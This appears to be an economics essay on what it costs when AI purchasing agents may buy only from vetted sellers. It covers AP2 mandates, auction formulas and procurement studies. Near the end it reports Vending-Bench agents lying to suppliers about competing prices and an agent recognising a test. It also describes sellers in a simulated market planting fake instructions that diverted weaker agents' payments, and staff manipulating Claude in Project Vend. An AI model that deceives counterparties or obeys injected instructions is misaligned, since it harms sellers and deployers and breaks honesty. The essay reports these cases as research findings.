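# The commercial cost of restricting AI agents to vetted counterparties

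## What a limit on counterparties is and how it is enforced

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions such as searching for a product, comparing offers, placing an order and paying. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and bears the results of its trades. The counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a trade, usually a seller. Deployers often check sellers in advance, which is called vetting, and let the agent buy only from a list of those that passed, called an allowlist. This rule keeps out bad sellers, but it also keeps out good ones, some of which would have charged less.

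In November 2026, Amazon Web Services began letting AI agents buy software on AWS Marketplace, its online catalogue of business software. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a company gives the agent a budget and rules. The rules specify which product categories are permitted and which purchases need a person's approval, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*, a summary of Shao's story. An agent building a corporate website might pick a login service such as Okta and pay for one month of it. How much the agent does alone is less clear. Haranas (2026) wrote in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* that buying no longer requires a human, while MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Migration Tools, Partner Training at AWS Keynote* describes a mode in which software runs the risk and compliance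 checks and a human confirms each purchase.

Shipping cartons make a plainer example. Suppose a manufacturer's agent buys 2,000 pallets of them a year at about $100 a pallet, or $200,000 in all. The manufacturer has vetted three suppliers. Five more would like to sell, but nobody has vetted them, so the agent must turn them away. (All figures for this buyer are illustrative.)

### What vetting checks, and why deployers want it

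Vetting a carton supplier means checking that the company is who it claims to be, that it is solvent enough to fill the orders it is paid for, that its cartons hold the stated weight, and that earlier customers got what they paid for. Vetting is one part of onboarding, the process of getting a new seller ready to trade, which also includes a contract, payment details and often a technical connection between the two firms' systems. Agents can already do some of this work. According to UA.News, Amazon's agents read vendors' SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's security controls, and cite the passages that support their conclusions.

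The obvious reason to limit an agent's counterparties is to prevent fraud. ACI Worldwide's guide *What are agentic payments?* describes a scammer who builds a convincing storefront that meets every one of an agent's criteria. The losses can be hard to spot because they build up over a series of purchases. ACI sells payment software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and the guide doesn't measure the danger. But the mechanism is easy to believe, because a scammer can design a storefront to fit the fixed criteria an agent uses to pick sellers.

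Honest sellers can also fail to deliver. If a carton maker takes payment for 40 pallets, about a week's supply, and then goes bankrupt, the manufacturer that ordered them loses $4,000 and may have nothing to ship its goods in.

Counterparties can also manipulate the agent itself. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes small shops that the company had its Claude models run in its offices. By the second phase the agent was good at finding suppliers and setting sensible prices, but staff could still trick it easily. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the shop's AI chief executive. The agent accepted the claim, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a human colleague had won the job. Newer models may be harder to trick. The staff who tricked this one, however, were colleagues whose identities nobody doubted.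 Vetting keeps out strangers who might try the same thing and gives the deployer somebody to pursue afterwards, but it does not make the agent harder to manipulate, and a vetted carton supplier could also try to trick it.

Firms also have legal reasons to limit counterparties. They must not pay parties under sanctions, so a person or a system has to screen payees. The deployer also tends to bear the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the overspend falls outside that authority, the agent owes the $50. A software agent cannot repay the money or be deterred by a penalty, so its deployer has more reason to prevent the loss.

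### Four places to refuse a trade

The manufacturer could name its three suppliers in the agent's instructions. This is a weak barrier, because a language model interprets its instructions and a seller can try to persuade it to make an exception. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit more reliably, because it applies the same rule whatever anyone has told the agent.

**The company's own supplier list.** Purchasing software had these lists before AI agents existed. Microsoft's *About approved vendors* describes a setting for each product that can allow any vendor, give a warning when a vendor isn't approved, or reject the order line if the vendor isn't approved for that product on that date. Approvals have start and end dates, so a supplier can drop off the list simply because nobody renewed its approval. Microsoft's help page for the resulting error message suggests either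 approving the vendor or switching off the check for the product. An agent with administrator rights could switch off the check itself in a few clicks, so enforcement depends on controlling who can change the list and its settings.

**The mandate.** A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in 2025, has one with a field for allowed merchants. When no human will be present at the purchase, it works roughly like this:

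1. The user approves a set of constraints, such as the goods and the permitted sellers, on a screen that no language model controls. The signed result is an "open" mandate, bound to the agent's own cryptographic key.
2. The agent finds the goods, and the seller signs a description of the exact sale.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that sale and presents it together with the open one.
4. The seller checks the sale against every constraint.

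Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the constraint fails if the seller's name is not among the allowed merchants, and the seller must return an error instead of completing the sale. The agent reveals only the list entries needed for the check, so a carton supplier need not learn which rivals are also on the list.

A fraudulent seller has no reason to enforce its own exclusion, so protection against fraud has to come from the payment side. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a matching field for allowed payees, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the party that holds the payment details to check the constraints before it releases a credential. If a deployer fills in the merchant field but leaves the payee field blank, the limit stops only sellers honest enough to enforce it. The protocol also requires all such checks to run in deterministic code, since it treats the agent as a potential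 attacker.

A scoped payment token is a substitute payment credential that works only within set limits. The version in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* carries a seller's identifier, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the agent can revoke it at any time. No other seller can collect payment with it. These limits protect the buyer's card from theft and overcharging, but the agent creates the token and fills in the seller, so a crook can still persuade the agent to issue a token in the crook's favour. To restrict the agent to vetted sellers, the deployer needs a separate program that checks the seller's identifier against the allowlist before any token goes out.

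Some platforms enforce the limit by connecting agents only to merchants that have enrolled. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* gives the example of "Buy with Pro", a feature that the AI search company Perplexity launched in 2024 with access to over 5,000 merchants. OpenAI's ChatGPT also enrols merchants. An agent can't buy from a seller outside the platform because it has no checkout to reach. PayPal describes AP2's current trust model as similarly resting on "curated allow-lists of trusted participants", with a plan to move towards automatic checks such as proof that a seller owns its web domain.

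When a deployer relies on a platform's list, the platform's operator decides which counterparties to admit, and it has its own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never know the lower offer existed. A deployer who relies on a platform's list should ask how sellers got onto it.

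A seller has to clear all of these barriers. If the manufacturer's list has three carton suppliers but only two have joined the platform its agent uses, the agent can buy from only those two. An estimate of the limit's cost should therefore count the sellers that the agent can reach.

### One condition among several

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it may drive itself, such as on certain roads, up to a certain speed and not in snow. The same idea fits any automated system approved to operate only under stated conditions. For a buying agent, the domain would set what it may buy, how much it may pay, how long it may keep buying and when it must hand over to a person. It would also set whom the agent may buy from, which is the limit on counterparties.

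*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs a worldwide system of company identifiers, gives nearly the same list. A treasury officer who lets an agent pay suppliers specifies the class of payment, the counterparties, the transaction ceilings, how long the authority lasts and when the agent must escalate. GLEIF separates this standing authority from a second check at the time of payment, which covers live sanctions screening, exclusion lists and spending thresholds that reset periodically. The second check is needed because a supplier's status can change after vetting. If a carton supplier that passed in January comes under sanctions in June, the check will stop the payment even though the agent's mandate still names the supplier.

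The other conditions also catch problems that an allowlist cannot. In Anthropic's shop, an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January. The shop's agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The engineer would have passed any vetting, but a rule on permitted types of contract would have caught the problem. If the other conditions are strict, the list of sellers can also be longer. For instance, a low spending cap on each order limits the loss from a mistake about a new supplier.

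### Limits on buyers

Sellers restrict their counterparties as well. A carton maker whose own agent sells on credit will want to know that the buyer can pay. ACI Worldwide states that card networks require agents to register before they can start transactions and block unregistered ones at authorization. AP2 also lets merchants choose which agents they work with. Riedl and Desai give a legal ground for such caution. Under the law of agency, it matters whether third parties know whom an agent acts for, because they need to judge whether they want to do business with that person.

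Some limits on buyers are accidental. Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) warn in *Inside agentic commerce* that an agent that buys at odd hours or in rapid succession can look like a fraud bot, so payment systems may decline a legitimate order. The manufacturer's agent could lose a supplier this way even though nobody decided to exclude that supplier.

### Three costs, and who bears them

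The limit costs money in three ways. The agent may pay higher prices because it has fewer offers to compare. Buyers learn what a good is worth by collecting competing offers, which economists call price discovery. New suppliers take longer to start because they must finish onboarding before the first order. Some sellers, especially small ones, never become approved counterparties.

Different people bear these costs. Suppose that the cheapest vetted supplier charges $100 a pallet and spends $93 to make and deliver it. One of the five unvetted sellers would charge $96 and has costs of $90. Both are reliable, though the manufacturer does not know this about the second. If the allowlist sends the whole year's order to the vetted supplier, the accounts look like this:

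| Party | Effect per pallet | Effect over 2,000 pallets |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (the deployer) | pays $4 more | −$8,000 |
| Excluded seller | misses $6 of profit | −$12,000 |
| Vetted supplier | earns $7 of profit | +$14,000 |
| All three together | costs are $3 higher | −$6,000 |

Much of what the manufacturer and the excluded seller lose becomes the vetted supplier's profit. The market as a whole loses the extra $3 a pallet spent making cartons in the more expensive factory. Adding the manufacturer's $8,000 loss to the excluded seller's $12,000 loss would overstate the cost of the limit more than threefold.

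AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* warns that a patchwork of closed payment systems would leave users with agents that work with only a few merchants. Small and medium-sized merchants would face the expense of connecting to several systems, which could keep them out, and the payments industry would lose the shared data it needs to detect fraud consistently. This argument comes from AP2's promoters and concerns incompatible systems more than allowlists, but allowlists can burden small merchants in a similar way. If each of twenty carton buyers runs its own vetting, a small carton maker has to pass twenty times to sell to them all.

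A purchasing manager considering only the manufacturer's interests would compare the extra $8,000 a year, plus the cost of vetting and delay, with the losses that the limit prevents. Losing a week's prepaid cartons costs $4,000, so preventing two such losses a year would cover the higher price. The manager would not count the excluded seller's $12,000, so a limit that is right for the deployer can still be too strict for the market as a whole.

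## Estimating the price lost when fewer sellers can quote

The price increase from the carton manufacturer's allowlist is the difference between what the company pays its three vetted suppliers and what it would have paid if the five unvetted sellers had competed too. The company knows only the first amount. Auction theory gives a rough first estimate of the difference, and governments' purchasing records show how reliable that estimate is.

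### A formula for the price

Suppose the manufacturer's agent buys through a descending auction. The agent keeps lowering the price while sellers drop out, and the last seller left gets the order at the price where its final rival quit. Beil (2010) explains in *Procurement Auctions* that a sensible seller stays in until the price reaches its own cost, because it makes money by winning above that cost and loses money by winning below it. The seller with the lowest cost therefore wins and is paid a price equal to the second-lowest cost.

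The manufacturer can't see anyone's costs, so it has to work with an average. Say that sellers' costs spread evenly between a low figure a and a high figure b. The costs of n sellers cut that range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The second-lowest cost sits two gaps above the bottom, which gives:

average price = a + 2(b − a)/(n + 1)

Suppose a pallet of cartons costs sellers between $80 and $120 to make and deliver. The average price is then $80 + $80/4, or $100, with three sellers and $80 + $80/9, or $88.89, with eight. For a buyer of 2,000 pallets a year, the difference is about $22,000 annually.

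| Sellers | Average price per pallet | Yearly bill | Saving from the last seller added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100.00 | $200,000 | |
| 4 | $96.00 | $192,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $93.33 | $186,667 | $5,333 |
| 6 | $91.43 | $182,857 | $3,810 |
| 7 | $90.00 | $180,000 | $2,857 |
| 8 | $88.89 | $177,778 | $2,222 |

The fourth seller saves the manufacturer $8,000 and the eighth saves only $2,222, so losing a seller costs much more when the list is short. If vetting a supplier costs $3,000 a year, the manufacturer should stop at six.

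About half of the $22,000 yearly saving is a transfer from the winning supplier's profit, and the rest comes from using a more efficient factory. The winner's own cost averages one gap above the bottom of the range, so it falls from $90 with three sellers to $84.44 with eight, which saves about $11,000 a year.

### Where the formula can go wrong

The result depends heavily on how much sellers' costs differ. If cartons cost between $95 and $105, the price with three sellers is still $100, but with eight it is $97.22, and the yearly saving shrinks to about $5,600. Two buyers with the same bill and the same number of suppliers can therefore lose very different amounts because of their allowlists.

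The formula also assumes that the five unvetted sellers' costs are drawn at random from the same range as those of the three vetted ones. If the manufacturer had picked the three cheapest of the eight, its list would already include the second-lowest cost, and adding the other five would save it nothing. If it had picked three well-known firms with high overheads, the formula would understate the saving. Some lists are short for reasons that have little to do with price. Beil mentions industrial auctions with only two suppliers, because testing new ones takes work or because engineers put off qualifying them.

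Another assumption is that suppliers bid honestly. Three suppliers who meet in every auction can agree to keep the price up more easily than eight can. If they do, the manufacturer pays more than the formula predicts and would gain more from letting an outsider bid.

Finally, the formula compares sellers on price alone. Beil suggests adding each seller's other costs to its bid. In Beil's example, a buyer of 80,000 units pays $0.30 a unit for shipping from one supplier, so the buyer adds $24,000 to that supplier's bid. Similarly, an unvetted carton maker that quotes $96 but needs $5 of freight costs more than a local one at $100. The formula also holds only if the agent takes the best offer it gets, which an AI agent may not do.

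### When the US military had to advertise

Since October 2001, US federal agencies have had to use a public website to advertise contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. Below that figure, officers can pin a notice to a board in the office and invite firms they already know, which is similar to buying from an allowlist. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) used the threshold to study what changes when other firms can compete.

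The study covered about 86,000 Defense Department contracts from fiscal years 2015 to 2019, each worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Many were for ordinary things such as software, medical supplies and maintenance. Contracts just below and just above $25,000 are much alike, except that officers advertised about 30% of those below the threshold and 50% of those above it. If bids or delays jump at $25,000, advertising is the likely cause. The threshold changed whether a contract was advertised in only a fifth of cases, so the average effect on those contracts is about five times the jump.

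Measuring the effect on price requires a different method, because a contract's price also determines whether it falls above or below the $25,000 line. Carril and colleagues compared the distribution of prices for advertised contracts with that for unadvertised ones, and calculated how far advertising must have lowered prices to produce the pattern. They also found that some officers had lowered their estimates to stay under the line, but too few to change the results much.

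Advertising raised the number of bids by roughly 60%, or about 2.3 extra bids on an average of 3.5. Award prices fell by 6%, which is about $1,500 on a contract at the threshold. The fall was 5% for goods and 7.8% for services. The carton formula also gives a fall of about 6% when the number of sellers goes from 3.5 to 5.8. The match is partly luck, since the $80-to-$120 range is made up, but it suggests that the formula isn't absurd.

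Advertised contracts also went to different firms. The winners were 14% less likely to be small businesses and were 60% farther from the buyer. Opening up a list therefore doesn't always help small sellers. The officers' informal lists seem to have favoured small local firms, and advertising exposed those firms to bigger rivals. A corporate allowlist with expensive vetting could easily favour larger firms instead.

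The new winners also performed worse. Carril and colleagues report that the probability of a cost overrun rose by 7% and that of a delay by 8%. Their regression estimates suggest that these figures are percentage points, which makes the increases larger than they appear, because only about one in ten contracts near the threshold overran.

Most of the increase in overruns and delays came from a change in which firms won. When Carril and colleagues compared contracts held by the same firm, the effect on overruns dropped from 7.6 percentage points to 2.2 and the effect on delays disappeared. Advertised contracts still drew about two more bids in that comparison, so tougher competition did not make a given firm perform noticeably worse. Advertising let in firms more prone to overruns, and an officer who had to take the lowest acceptable quote could rarely turn them away.

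Whether advertising saved the buyer money depended on what it was buying. The increase in overruns and delays was concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases, such as medical services and running facilities. For the other three quarters, Carril and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. In their model of the whole process, advertising lowers the final price, including overruns, of simple goods and raises that of complex ones. The model puts the average saving from the $25,000 rule at 0.94% compared with never advertising. A rule that advertised nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save 2.39%, or about $104 million a year more than the $25,000 rule.

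Cartons are close to the simple end, where Carril and colleagues also rank fuel and lumber, so the manufacturer could expect to keep most of the saving. An agent hiring a firm to redesign a warehouse could not expect the same, which is a good reason to set the limit separately for each kind of purchase.

The officers responded far more to an expected price cut than to an equal percentage rise in overruns. Carril and colleagues think this may be because the people who award contracts often don't manage them afterwards. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on the quoted price has the same incentive to let in too many sellers.

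### More than 2,000 Danish tenders

*The impact of competition for public contracts on public finances* (Aagaard and Linaa, 2024) examines 2,223 Danish public tenders from 2015 to 2022. Aagaard and Linaa, economists at Denmark's competition authority, divided each tender's winning price by the value the buyer had estimated before bids came in, so they could compare contracts as different as a bridge and a batch of computers. The table gives the price reduction relative to a tender with a single bid.

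| Bids received | All 2,223 tenders | 471 restricted tenders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| 6 or more | 12.8% | 14.2% |

With four bids, buyers paid 10 to 13% less than with one, and each further bid tended to save less than the one before, as in the formula. More bids also protected buyers from very bad deals. About 16% of tenders with one or two bids ended with a price at least 20% above the buyer's estimate, compared with just under 9% of those with five.

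These figures are correlations, and the buyer's estimate could distort them. If a buyer sets its estimate much too high, the contract looks lucrative and attracts more bidders, and the winning price looks low compared with the estimate. Restricted tenders are less exposed to this problem because the buyer screens applicants on their finances and experience and limits how many may bid. The saving in restricted tenders was slightly larger, at 2.9% per extra bid against 2.5% overall, though few of the separate figures in the right-hand column are statistically significant.

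Restricted tenders are also the closest match to an allowlist, because every bidder has passed a check. They show how much a buyer gains from adding vetted sellers, but it may gain less from adding unvetted ones. Aagaard and Linaa did not measure work quality, so an effect like the American overruns would not appear in their results. They argue that buyers should handle poor delivery with legal remedies and monitoring, not by limiting who can bid. Those tools are more practical for a government with lawyers than for a small firm that has prepaid a supplier it can't find.

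Going from three bids to six or more cuts the price by about 6% in either column. That would save the manufacturer $11,000 to $13,000 a year, a little over half of the formula's $22,000. The American figure for goods, a 5% cut for about two more bids, would save it $10,000. I expect a real carton buyer's saving to be closer to these figures than to the formula's, because some of the sellers it admits won't quote.

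Estimates from other countries vary widely. In the earlier studies that Aagaard and Linaa collect, the saving from one more bid ranges from about 2% to 18%. *Competition effects in EU external aid supply tenders* (García Lafuente and Mochón Sáez, 2021) covers only goods, mostly machinery and computers, and estimates that more bidders could save a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the reference price.

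### Why a buyer might want few bids

If bids are worth this much, it is odd that buyers collect so few. Kang and Miller (2021), in *Winning by Default*, studied 6,981 US federal contracts for computing and telecommunications from fiscal years 2004 to 2015, excluding those for which the law ruled out competition. Contracting officers sought competing bids for only 34% of these contracts, and the average contract drew 1.6 bids.

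Kang and Miller argue that officers seek few bids because an extra one would gain them little, and found little sign of laziness or favouritism. In their model, a seller has either low or high costs. On average 94% of sellers have low costs, so an officer who deals with the first firm that comes along will rarely get a high-cost one. The officer can also bargain. By offering a choice between a fixed price and a price that adjusts to events, a skilled negotiator gets the low-cost seller to give up much of the profit that a rival bid would have taken away. Each extra bid also costs about $1,700 to find.

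Kang and Miller then simulated a rule that forces officers to search harder for bidders. It brings in about 0.8 more bids per contract and saves $950 in payments, on an average price of roughly $363,000, but adds $1,340 in search costs, so the buyer ends up worse off. The result changes if sellers' costs differ more. If only half of sellers were in the low-cost group, officers in the model would want about 6.5 bids.

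Part of this conclusion follows from an assumption in the method. Nobody recorded what it cost an officer to find another bidder, so Kang and Miller inferred the cost by assuming that officers were already seeking the right number of bids. Under that assumption, a rule that makes them seek more is bound to look wasteful. As a check, Kang and Miller show that their estimated costs tend to be higher on contracts that officers advertised for longer per bid received. This gives the estimates some support, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that officers stopped seeking bids too early.

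An AI agent can ask eight sellers for a quote almost as cheaply as three, so the $1,700 doesn't apply here, although vetting the extra five still costs money. The point about similar sellers still applies in full. In the narrow $95-to-$105 range, even a perfect auction among eight carton makers saves only $5,600.

### The winner's curse

More bidders can push the price up. Carton makers have to guess what paper will cost over the coming year. The seller with the lowest guess bids lowest and wins, then finds out that paper costs more than it thought. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) separates a harsh version, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which it makes less than it expected.

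Sensible sellers anticipate the winner's curse and add a margin to their estimates. Suppose cartons will cost every seller $100 a pallet, but each seller's estimate is equally likely to be off by any amount up to $10 either way. The lowest of three estimates averages $95, so sellers who all add the same margin need $5 to break even. The lowest of eight averages $92.22, so they need $7.78. The larger margin cancels the lower estimate, and the manufacturer pays an average of $100 a pallet with either three or eight sellers.

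This seems to happen in real auctions. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, studied New Jersey state procurement auctions and found that, for a large subset, the median cost to the buyer rose as competition increased. The economist Somaini found bidding that fits the same explanation in Michigan, where four of the five largest firms bid no lower on projects next to their competitors' plants.

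The winner's curse applies only when sellers are unsure about a cost they share. If they know their costs, and those costs differ because one seller has a newer factory, more bidders should lower the price in line with the formula. A carton buyer can get closer to that case by tying the contract price to a published paper index, so that sellers compete on the costs they know.

If the manufacturer uses a longer list to split its 2,000 pallets among eight suppliers, each gets a short production run and may charge more per pallet. Keisler and Buehring (2005), in *How Many Vendors Does It Take to Screw Down a Price*, modelled a buyer of a fixed total quantity from sellers with economies of scale, and found that attempts to foster competition could raise costs or lower them. The manufacturer can avoid the short runs by having all eight suppliers compete for the whole order.

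### Measuring the loss with shadow quotes

The manufacturer can ask its five excluded sellers what they would charge, which it can't learn from the Danish and Pentagon averages. Its agent can do this by collecting shadow quotes, which are offers from unvetted sellers used only for comparison, with no purchase.

The manufacturer places about 50 orders a year, each for 40 pallets. It could pick ten of them at random and, for each one, have the agent send all eight sellers the same specification, quantity and delivery date on the same day. The selection should be random because staff would tend to choose orders where the vetted price already looks high. The agent adds freight to each quote, then subtracts the lowest quote overall from the lowest quote from a vetted supplier. If a vetted supplier is cheapest, the gap is recorded as zero and kept in the results.

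Suppose an unvetted seller is cheapest on six of the ten orders, by an average of $9 a pallet. The gap on the other four orders is zero, so the average over all ten is $5.40 a pallet. At 2,000 pallets a year, the allowlist appears to cost $10,800 annually. Leaving out the four orders with no gap would raise the estimate to $18,000.

Even a careful estimate can mislead if it relies on quotes from sellers outside the allowlist, because a seller that can't win has no reason to quote honestly. In the auction, a seller won't bid below its cost because it might win and lose money. A seller that can't win doesn't face that risk. Some will ignore the request or send their list price, which makes the allowlist look cheaper than it is. Others will quote very low prices, hoping to get onto the list.

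A fraudster can quote any price because it doesn't intend to deliver, and it will usually quote low. An honest seller's low quote can also understate the final price. Carril and colleagues found that lower bids tended to go with larger overruns, especially for services, so later charges would have offset some of the saving from a low quote.

Picking the lowest quote makes all this worse. If the five outsiders would really charge $100, the same as the vetted suppliers, but quote carelessly, anywhere between $90 and $110, the lowest of the five quotes will average $93.33. The manufacturer would see a false saving of $6.67 a pallet, or more than $13,000 a year.

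The best remedy is to give outsiders a chance of winning a real order with their quotes. The manufacturer could promise to vet whichever outsider quotes best each quarter and, if it passes, give it a trial order at the quoted price. Sellers then have a reason to answer and a reason not to promise too much, and the manufacturer can compare the quote with the final bill. If trial orders cost $4 a pallet more than quoted, the $9 gap on those six orders is really $5, and the yearly loss is $6,000 instead of $10,800.

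Shadow quotes can also understate the price lost, because they leave out any price cuts the vetted suppliers might make if outsiders could win the business. A vetted supplier that knows it has only two rivals has little reason to cut its price, and it won't react to a comparison it never hears about.

The manufacturer can use bids from its vetted suppliers to help estimate whether recruiting others would lower the price. In *When to Deploy Test Auctions in Sourcing*, Beil, Chen and colleagues analyse a buyer who first auctions part of an order among existing suppliers, then uses the result to decide how many new ones to recruit for the rest. Suppose suppliers' costs are spread evenly from $80 to $120, and the three carton makers bid for 400 pallets. If the price ends at $84, only one outsider in ten could go lower, and none by more than $4, so recruiting is probably not worth the effort.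 If the price ends at $110, three in four could go lower.

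## Whether AI agents get better deals from a wider choice of sellers

The carton formula assumes that the buyer compares every offer and takes the best one. An AI agent could do this more easily than a purchasing clerk, but in one large test most agents took the first offer they received. If the manufacturer's agent does the same, adding five more sellers won't lower the price the manufacturer pays, so it won't pay more by keeping the allowlist.

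### Why agents should make choice more valuable

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market is itself costly, because buyers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that sellers keep to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do these jobs for little more than the price of the computing. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once and search a whole market where a person would have to sample. Shahidi and colleagues expect purchasing between businesses to be among the first areas where agents catch on.

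An allowlist costs a buyer more when getting quotes is cheap. Suppose a clerk at the carton manufacturer spends $120 worth of time getting and comparing each quote. With 50 orders a year, each extra seller costs $6,000 in clerk time. By the formula, a fourth seller saves $8,000 a year but a fifth saves less than $6,000, so the clerk would stop at four. An allowlist of three then costs the manufacturer only $2,000 a year, net of the clerk time it saves. An agent that collects quotes for almost nothing would use all eight sellers, so the same allowlist would cost about $22,000 a year, before any spending on vetting.

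This argument is theoretical, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect as an empirical question. They also warn of congestion and of sellers making their prices harder to compare. If every buyer's agent asks every carton maker for a quote each week, most requests will not lead to an order, and some carton makers will stop answering. Others may quote a low base price and add surcharges for pallets, fuel and small orders.

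### A simulated market with 300 businesses

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market to see how AI agents cope with choice. The market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. In one version, the businesses were Mexican restaurants, and each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, wrote to some of them, received priced proposals and paid for one.

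The researchers scored each purchase like this:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every dish and every extra, and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the dishes. If a customer's dishes cost $12 on average, the right meal is worth $24. An agent that finds it for $11 scores 13, and one that pays $11 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores −11. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all customers.

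The agents did worse when they had more sellers to choose from. With 100 search results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 and 4.3% for GPT-4o, the smallest fall of any model. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the models that explored more did not get better results.

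Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer list hurt results in two steps. An agent that writes to many unsuitable restaurants has more irrelevant text to process, and the first proposals it receives are more likely to be poor. The agent then tends to accept an early proposal. In a separate test, agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices. A restaurant therefore gained more from answering quickly than from improving its food or cutting its price.

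This bias can matter more to a carton buyer than the number of sellers on the list. Suppose carton makers quote anywhere between $90 and $110 a pallet, and their quotes arrive in random order.

| What the agent does | Average price, 3 sellers | Average price, 8 sellers | Yearly cost of the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first quote | $100.00 | $100.00 | $0 |
| Compares the first three quotes | $95.00 | $95.00 | $0 |
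| Compares every quote | $95.00 | $92.22 | $5,556 |

Even with only the three vetted suppliers, an agent that takes the first quote wastes $10,000 a year, almost twice what the manufacturer could save by adding the other five. The manufacturer should fix this before it lengthens the list. Ordinary software can hold all quotes until a deadline, add the freight and show them to the agent together, ranked by total price. Suppliers then gain nothing by answering first, and the software costs far less than vetting five carton makers.

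The 65% fall is a poor guide for cartons. The researchers built about three restaurants around each customer's order, so most of a list of 100 would have been a poor match, whereas all eight carton makers sell what the manufacturer needs. The models are also old (GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the others in 2025), and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suspect the effect came from the limits of those agents and the design of the market. They published the code, so a deployer can repeat the test with a current model and a catalogue of its own suppliers.

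Another of their results should carry over better. When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome, so a well-chosen short list did little harm.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or fake instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation but was weaker against the most aggressive fake instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheat. With an agent like that, a list of eight good carton makers and one cheat could be worse than a list of three, because the cheat might get every order.

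More recently, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared AI agents with people in an earlier experiment, in markets where sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. The agents generally took part more often than the people had, but they used less of the choice available, concentrating their trade on far fewer sellers. Some buyers' agents kept going back to sellers even though they would have earned more by not trading. If the manufacturer's agent behaves this way, approving five more carton makers may leave most orders with the same one or two.

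### Finding honest suppliers without an allowlist

*Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test of buying and covers much newer models. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real shops. Each agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance at the end. The agent has no allowlist, so it must search the internet for suppliers, email them and decide which to trust. Some quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and supply another. Honest suppliers also bargain hard, and one the agent relies on can go out of business.

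The table gives selected average scores, rounded to the nearest $100, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the standings in mid-November.

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
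| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

All of these agents made a good profit in a market that contained cheats, which suggests that an agent can manage without an allowlist. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the best score, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get stock at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. In the carton formula, going from three sellers to eight cuts the price by 11%, so an agent that overpays by 40% loses more through poor buying than through an allowlist that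 limits it to three sellers instead of eight.

Fable 5.2 also recognised the test. It recalled the paper that describes the benchmark and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution. But a model that suspects its suppliers are fake may bargain differently with real ones, so its score is weak evidence of how it would buy cartons.

Some agents also lied to get lower prices. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Claude then told a rival supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too, but GPT-6 Astra never did. A deployer shouldn't want such savings, especially from three suppliers it depends on. But the episode shows how much a competing offer helps in bargaining. A real shadow quote from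 an unvetted carton maker would give the manufacturer's agent the same leverage without lying.

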